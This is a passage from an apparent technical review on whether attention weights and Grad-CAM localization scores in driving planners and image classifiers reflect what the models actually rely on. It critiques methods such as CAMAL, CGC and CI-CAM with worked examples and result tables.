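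In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested attention in PlanT 2.0, a transformer that plans a car's speed and path from a list of nearby objects. The test required no bounding boxes or thresholded maps. Each vehicle or pedestrian is a single input with a position, heading and type, so the researchers could remove one exactly and leave the others unchanged. They did this in more than 80,000 simulated scenes.

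They defined the relevance of object $o$ as

$$R_o=\max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{D_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right),$$

where $\Delta v_o$ is the change in planned speed after its removal and $D_o$ is the average displacement of the planned path. An object counted as relevant if $R_o$ exceeded 1. The two divisors come from a control. Merely listing the same objects in a different order changes the plan a little, and 99% of those changes were below these values.

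Lusvarghi and Gozalvez combined the attention weights in three ways. To decide which objects attention picked out, they ranked the objects and looked for the first large drop between consecutive objects. The table shows results for the sum of all the weights. Recall is the share of relevant objects that attention picked out, and precision is the share of picked objects that were relevant.

| Measure (%) | Straight road, one lane each way | Straight road, several lanes | Intersection, one lane each way | Intersection, several lanes |
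|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| Recall, two relevant objects | No such scenes | 48.6 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
| Precision, one object picked | 27.9 | 25.1 | 52.0 | 50.9 |
| Precision, two objects picked | 25.8 | 18.5 | 49.4 | 47.3 |

Recall of about 48% with two relevant objects is consistent with finding one of the two in almost every scene. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez trace the pattern to a tendency to pick the object directly ahead. PlanT 2.0 learned by imitating a rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to the vehicle in front, so on a simple road that vehicle is often the relevant object. At an intersection, attention could stay on a departing car ahead and miss one crossing the planned path. The recall and precision figures come from different settings of the required drop, each chosen to favour that measure, so no single setting achieves both.

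The reference based on removing objects has limits too. Removing one object at a time can miss two vehicles when either alone would be enough to make the car brake. High attention on those vehicles would then count as a false alarm and lower the measured precision, even though together they do matter. The cut-off also treats a change of 1.9 m/s as irrelevant. These problems could explain some of the false alarms, but not the missed objects, because removing any one of those changed the plan substantially.

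The study's inputs are objects rather than pixels, and it measures attention rather than Grad-CAM, so its figures do not transfer to image classifiers. Attention often failed to identify the objects that changed the output. Coarse grids and badly drawn boxes cannot explain these failures, because every object was a separate input.

### A shortcut of adjustable strength

We rarely know in advance how strongly a classifier relies on a cue in natural photographs, but we can influence this by planting a cue in a chosen share of the training images. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a coloured block at a fixed position, with a different colour for each class. For one collection of faces and one of everyday scenes, they trained separate classifiers with the block in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10 percentage points.

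The measure of reliance on the block was each classifier's accuracy on clean images minus its accuracy on images with blocks. A classifier that scores 60% on clean images and 95% with the blocks would have a gap of −35 points. In the validation set with blocks, the blocks appeared at the same rate as in the training images.

They used this experiment to test their own method, which hides the part of an image that shows a concept, such as eyeglasses, and records the change in the classifier's output as that concept's attribution. As a classifier comes to rely on the block, hiding real concepts should change its output less. The average size of the attributions correlated with the accuracy gap at 0.85 for faces (26 concepts) and 0.82 for scenes (103 concepts). TCAV, an older method that looks for directions in a network's internal values that correspond to concepts, had correlations of 0.27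 for faces and −0.42 for scenes.

The paper's text describes a correlation with clean accuracy over four rates, while its table describes one with the accuracy gap over all 11. The reported significance levels are consistent with 11 rates. Either way, the planted share rises steadily across the classifiers, so any quantity that falls steadily as it rises will correlate strongly with the gap. The correlation shows that the attributions respond in the right direction, but not that they measure reliance accurately at each rate.

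Tokas and colleagues tested the size of attributions but did not score their location. Rescaling a score map to run from 0 to 1 removes the information about size. The same 11 classifiers could be used to test localization scores directly, because the block's position is known. One could record the energy share on the block and on the object at each rate, then cover the block and measure how many answers change. If the energy share on the object stayed high while covering the block changed more and more answers, the score would not reflect the growing reliance on the shortcut.

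## Training a classifier to localize better

Researchers can train a classifier so that its score maps fall on the object more often. If this also made the classifier rely more on the object, it would be an easy way to reduce reliance on context and spurious cues. Most such methods add a term to the training loss that either penalizes map values outside an annotated region or rewards maps that stay consistent across flips and crops of the image. Both kinds of term can raise localization scores, but few of the experiments alter the annotated object, so they seldom show directly whether the classifier relies on it more.

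### Penalizing the map outside the object

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, compute a Grad-CAM map for each training image and compare it with an outline of the object. With $H$ for the map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $T$ for the object and $B$ for the background, they take the average map value in each region,

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j)\in T}H_{ij},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(i,j)\in B}H_{ij},$$

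and add $\lambda(\beta-\alpha)$ to the usual classification loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term.

Suppose a duck fills 16 cells of a 64-cell grid. A map that is 1 on the whole duck and 0 elsewhere gives $\beta-\alpha=-1$. A map that marks only two cells of the head gives −0.125, although its energy share is also 100%. The loss is therefore lower for maps that cover the whole duck, whereas a penalty on background energy alone would be the same for both maps. Hundal and colleagues chose full coverage because they agree with researchers who think reliable decisions require the whole object. But if a classifier needs only the head, their loss is lower for a map that marks more than the classifier uses.

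KC and Zhang (2021), in *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations*, penalize the gradient of the classification loss $\ell$ with respect to each pixel $x_j$, with separate weights inside and outside the annotated box:

$$\ell+\lambda_1\sum_{j\in\text{box}}\Big(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_{j\notin\text{box}}\Big(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2.$$

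This is closer to reliance than a penalty on a Grad-CAM map, since a pixel's gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in that pixel. But the penalty also depends on confidence. With two classes, let $z$ be the lead of the correct class's raw score over the other and $p$ the probability of the correct class. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j}=-(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_j}.$$

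If $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the factor $1-p$ falls from 0.4 to 0.01. The squared penalty then becomes 1,600 times smaller, even if the lead $z$ depends on the background as much as before.

### Rewarding consistent maps

Consistency losses need no boxes or outlines. If someone flips a photograph from left to right, a sensible map should flip with it. Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC) trains for this by computing a map in two ways. It transforms the map of the original image $x_i$, and it also makes a new map from the transformed image. With $g$ for the mapping method, $T_i$ for the transformation applied to image $i$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ for cosine similarity, the loss for one image is

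$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)},$$

where the sum runs over all images in the training batch and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low if the two maps of the same image resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other images. With $\tau=0.5$ and two images in the batch, a similarity of 0.9 to its own map and 0.5 to the other image's map gives a loss of 0.37. If the similarity to its own map also falls to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.69.

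Nothing in this loss identifies the object. Flipping a photograph moves the water along with everything else, so a map that always marks the water can be perfectly consistent. Training may still improve localization indirectly. For instance, compact maps in different places overlap less than broad ones, so the comparison with other images may favour compact maps.

### Why training on a score weakens it as evidence

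A network can often improve its map without changing its predictions. In the earlier four-cell grid, the duck contributes 4 and each of the three water cells contributes 2, so the class score is the average, 2.5, and the energy share is 4/10, or 40%. If training adds mixing between cells, equivalent to one extra layer, that moves the water's evidence into the duck's cell, the map becomes 10 on the duck and 0 elsewhere, and the energy share rises to 100%. The class score is still 2.5, and painting out the water still lowers it by 1.5.

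The network would have to determine where to move the evidence, but the middle of the frame would be a good guess in many photographs. A location penalty on the map equally rewards moving the evidence and learning to ignore the water, so which one training finds depends on which is easier.

Map training can make a high localization score weaker evidence that a classifier relies on the object. Suppose that, without map training, 80% of classifiers that rely on the object get a high score, and so do 40% of those that rely on context. If the two kinds are equally common, a classifier with a high score has a 67% chance of relying on the object. If map training raises the two percentages to 98% and 90%, and the two kinds remain equally common, that chance falls to 52%. Training might also make reliance on the object more common, which would raise the 52%, but establishing that requires a test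 other than the score.

### Brain tumours

Akter and colleagues tested CGC on 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients. Each slice shows a meningioma, glioma or pituitary tumour, which experienced radiologists had outlined. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks with and without the consistency loss and used the outlines only for scoring. They divided the data into five folds, keeping all of a patient's slices in the same fold, and tested on each fold in turn. The table gives means and standard deviations across folds. For region removal, they split each slice into 70 regions and removed the highest-ranked ones first.

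| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.63 ± 1.91 | 94.87 ± 1.56 |
| Pointing game (%) | 27.24 ± 3.76 | 36.02 ± 4.00 |
| Energy share (%) | 11.17 ± 1.60 | 18.01 ± 2.70 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Localization clearly improved, but of the three faithfulness tests, insertion got better, deletion got worse and region removal stayed the same. The spread across folds makes the changes in insertion and deletion uncertain. If one treats the folds as independent, these changes are only about 1.2 and 1.1 times their standard errors, compared with about 3.6 and 4.9 times for the gains in the pointing game and energy share. The results are therefore compatible with no change in faithfulness. All the runs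 used a single random seed, so the spread across folds does not show how much the results would vary with a different seed.

Pituitary tumours are the most striking case. Accuracy on them was 94.87% with ordinary training and 94.26% with CGC, yet the pointing game scores were only 7.13% and 12.67%. The energy share rose from 3.21% to 5.11%, which still left about 95% of the map's total outside the tumour. The network may have been using known non-tumour cues in the collection, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. But small tumours lower both scores, and the paper doesn't report how much of each slice the tumours cover. As Akter and colleagues acknowledge, the low scores alone therefore don't establish that the network relied on these cues.

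The faithfulness results with ordinary training also differ greatly between tumour types:

| Tumour type | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Glioma | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Pituitary | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The tumor types with the best and worst insertion scores swap places on deletion. This may be because the network tends to predict "meningioma" when most of the picture is missing. Both tests include many such pictures, so this tendency would raise both scores for meningioma and lower both for the other types, regardless of the map.

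CGC may have made the network less inclined to answer "meningioma" when shown a damaged picture. For meningioma, insertion fell to 0.90 and deletion to 0.41, as one would expect from such a change. Some of the overall change in deletion could therefore come from how the networks respond to damaged pictures and not from their maps. Testing both networks on pictures with pixels removed in random order would help separate the two effects.

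The cropping used in training may also have encouraged the network to use non-tumour cues. Some crops kept as little as 8% of the slice and could leave the tumour out entirely. A network can label a crop without the tumour correctly only by chance or by using other evidence.

Akter and colleagues showed example maps but did not measure consistency, so it is unclear how well CGC achieved its direct aim. Their experiment supports their claim that better localization need not bring better faithfulness. But because they did not alter the tumours, it is also unclear whether the CGC network relied on the tumour more than the other network did. Replacing the tumour with healthy-looking tissue and comparing the two networks' drops in accuracy would test this.

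### Gains in both localization and removal tests

CAMAL's results look much better. Hundal and colleagues trained six network designs on breast ultrasound scans, photographs of pets and photographs of flowers, with ten folds for each combination. The table compares ordinary training with CAMAL on the pet photographs, where the task is to identify the breed.

| Network | IoU, ordinary (%) | IoU, CAMAL (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, CAMAL (%) |
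|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 10.8 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 78.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 3.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| EfficientNet | 8.8 | 71.3 | 83.4 | 85.6 |
| ViT | 7.9 | 79.9 | 86.6 | 84.0 |
| Swin | 8.9 | 73.4 | 89.4 | 90.8 |
| MaxViT | 7.5 | 73.9 | 93.8 | 93.9 |

IoU rose by 56 to 72 points. Accuracy usually rose too, but it fell slightly for ViT, which had the largest gain in IoU, and hardly changed for MaxViT.

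Hundal and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests. They report a gain in faithfulness of "over 35%", but that is relative to networks whose maps they had trained to match regions chosen by CLIP, which were often fragmentary or in the wrong place. Relative to ordinary training, CAMAL lowered the area under the deletion curve by 13.6% and raised the area under the insertion curve by 6.4%. Both are improvements, and both figures combine all 18 pairs of network and dataset.

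These tests still don't show that CAMAL increased reliance on the animal. They remove the pixels the map ranks highest, so they remove the animal only when the map covers it, and after ordinary training the map mostly fell elsewhere. Suppose a classifier's probability for "duck" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 without the duck and from 0.9 to 0.8 without the water. The test would measure a drop of 0.8 for a map that marks the duck and 0.1 for a map that marks the water, although the classifier is the same. CAMAL could therefore have improved the map of a classifier that already relied on the animal.

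The baseline scores make this plausible. A map that marks the entire picture has an IoU equal to the fraction of the picture that the object covers. In pet portraits this is usually well over 11%, so the ordinary maps probably scored worse than this uninformative one. Yet the same networks identified the breed in 73% to 94% of images, which would be hard to do from the background. Testing both networks on pictures with the outlined animal removed would show whether the one trained with CAMAL depended more on the animal.

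Training can greatly change a network's map with little effect on its accuracy. On the pets, MaxViT had an IoU of 4.8% and an accuracy of 94.3% when guided by CLIP, compared with 74.0% and 94.1% when guided by the outlines. Networks that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs may still rely on different parts of the image, but a localization score that training can change this much is weak evidence of what the classifier needs.

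Hundal and colleagues also trained agents to play scenarios from a shooting game. CAMAL raised the overlap between the agents' maps and the relevant targets, but the improvement in game scores was not statistically significant.

### Why the results differ

CAMAL uses outlines in training and changed the maps much more than CGC did. After CGC training, 82% of the map's total still lay outside the tumour, so even a real connection between localization and faithfulness might have had little visible effect. The CAMAL experiment was also much larger, which makes small changes easier to detect.

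The kind of evidence in the images may matter more. The evidence for a breed is mainly on the animal, so an accurate map of a good breed classifier should fall there. Moving a misplaced map onto the animal brings it closer to what the classifier uses. In the brain scans, evidence outside the tumour also predicts the label. If the classifier uses this evidence, moving the map onto the tumour without changing the classifier makes the map less faithful. Applying CAMAL to the brain scans would test this explanation. CAMAL's results on breast ultrasound could also help, but the published deletion and insertion curves combine all three collections.

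KC and Zhang provide a different comparison because they trained one of their networks on bird photographs with everything outside the box blacked out. Their localization score is top-1 localization accuracy. For their crop test, they cut out the box drawn from the map and ran the classifier on it. They scored this test as $\log a-\log p$, where $a$ is the fraction of the picture inside the box (at least 0.05) and $p$ is the probability of the correct species. Lower scores are better, so the test favors small boxes and confident correct answers.

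| Training | Localization (%) | Crop test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.6 | 0.466 |
| Background blacked out | 30.0 | 0.396 |
| Equal gradient penalties inside and outside the box | 30.0 | 0.343 |
| Separate gradient penalties | 34.3 | 0.283 |

The network trained with blacked-out backgrounds had almost no opportunity to learn background cues, yet it localized less well than the network with separate penalties. This doesn't prove that it relied less on the background, because ordinary backgrounds, which were absent from its training, might disrupt its predictions. Still, the result is a reason not to choose between training methods by their maps. Training with equal penalties, which uses no information about the box, also had a higher average localization score than ordinary training, but that average is unreliable because the scores had a standard deviation of 16.9 points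 over three runs.

The crop test does change the image, and it suggests that the region inside the predicted box came closer to being enough for the classifier to reach its answer. The test doesn't check whether a different background would change that answer, and a more accurate classifier would also score better on it.

A model trained to produce better maps can also come to rely more on the relevant region, as happened in the noise tests in *Saliency-R1*. Those tests altered the same kinds of region before and after training, a comparison the CGC and CAMAL experiments lack.

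### Changing the data or the effect of attention

Researchers can also train on photographs in which context is a poor guide to the object. Kattakinda and Feizi (2022), in *FOCUS*, collected about 21,000 photographs of ten kinds of object and labelled the time of day, weather and location in each. Eight networks trained on large image collections were 15 to 20 percentage points less accurate when the location was unusual for the object, as with a ship on grass. They then retrained only the final layer of seven of these networks on 70% of the photographs. On the remaining 30%, one transformer's accuracy rose by 40% for images with one unusual attribute and by 56% for images with two.

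This is evidence about performance in changed settings, which a localization score doesn't provide. But some of the gain may come from learning which labels are possible. Before retraining, a network could label a ship as "seashore", one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but that label was never correct in the new training photographs.

Kattakinda and Feizi also show three images in which the Grad-CAM map moved onto the object after retraining. One shows a cat in water, which the network classified as "brown bear" before retraining and "tabby cat" afterward. Each map shows the evidence for the class the network predicted, so the two maps concern different classes. The original network's map for "tabby cat" might also have fallen on the cat. Comparing maps for the same class would separate the effect of retraining from the effect of mapping a different class.

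In *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, Rašajski, Makantasis and colleagues (2026) train a network that predicts emotions from faces, supervising its attention by its effect on the prediction rather than by its position. During training they replace the attention weights with random ones, subtract the resulting prediction from the original, and train this difference to match the correct label. Adding this loss term raised the average combined score on three tasks from 0.86 to 0.90 with one pretrained network and from 1.13 to 1.16 with another, though the confidence intervals were wide (at least ±0.10). The method rewards any attention that helps predict the label in the training data, which could include attention to a spurious cue.

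### A causal model of context

Shao, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Weakly-supervised Object Localization via Causal Intervention*, try to remove the influence of context with a method called CI-CAM. In their causal model, context affects both the image features and the label, so the two can be associated even where the feature is not part of the object. They propose to correct for this with backdoor adjustment, which considers each context separately and weights it by how common it is overall:

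$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_c P(Y\mid X,c)\,P(c).$$

For example, suppose that every photograph shows either water or farmland, and that 90% of white-feathered birds photographed on water are ducks, compared with 20% of those on farmland. If 80% of the photographs with white feathers show water, the ordinary probability of "duck" given white feathers is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76. If only 30% of all photographs show water, the adjusted probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41.

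CI-CAM replaces this sum with one stored grid per class, called the context pool. During training, it updates each grid with the class activation maps of images that the network assigns to that class. For a new image, it uses the predicted class's grid to strengthen the image's features at certain places. It ignores the grids of all other classes, so it does not average over contexts. The stored grid also records where in the frame the evidence for a class usually lies, not what the background looks like. When photographers centre their subjects, the grid may do little more than add weight to the middle of the picture.

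The experiments do not go beyond accuracy, localization scores and example maps. On CUB, CI-CAM raised top-1 localization from 52.54% to 58.39%, a gain of 5.85 points over the method it builds on. Most of this came from a second classifier that shares the first one's weights:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Top-1 localization (%) | Well-placed boxes, whatever the predicted label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
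| Two classifiers, no context pool | 74.43 | 57.16 | 75.37 |
| Two classifiers with context pool | 75.56 | 58.39 | 75.68 |

The pool added 1.23 points to top-1 localization but only 0.31 points to the share of well-placed boxes, so much of its apparent benefit may come from better classification. The share of well-placed boxes ranged from 75.68% to 77.80% depending on the pool's update rate, a much larger difference than the 0.31 points gained by adding the pool. None of these results shows that the classifier relied less on context, a claim that swapping backgrounds would have tested directly.

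The follow-up by Shao, Luo and colleagues (2023), *Knowledge-guided Causal Intervention for Weakly-supervised Object Localization*, does alter images during training. It uses two auxiliary networks to guide the final one, and one of them learns to classify both ordinary pictures and pictures that contain only the foreground. When the final network learned from this auxiliary network's class probabilities alone, its accuracy on CUB rose by 1.1 to 2.3 points across all three network designs, but its MaxBoxAccV2 fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points. With guidance from both auxiliary networks, both accuracy and localization improved.

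The other auxiliary network learns to give the correct label a high score on the foreground picture and a low score on the background picture. This could reduce reliance on context if the two pictures separated the object from its surroundings, but the foreground comes from the network's own map. If the map covers both the duck and the water, both appear in the foreground picture and are missing from the background picture. A classifier that relies on the water can then achieve a low loss without learning to recognize a duck on land.
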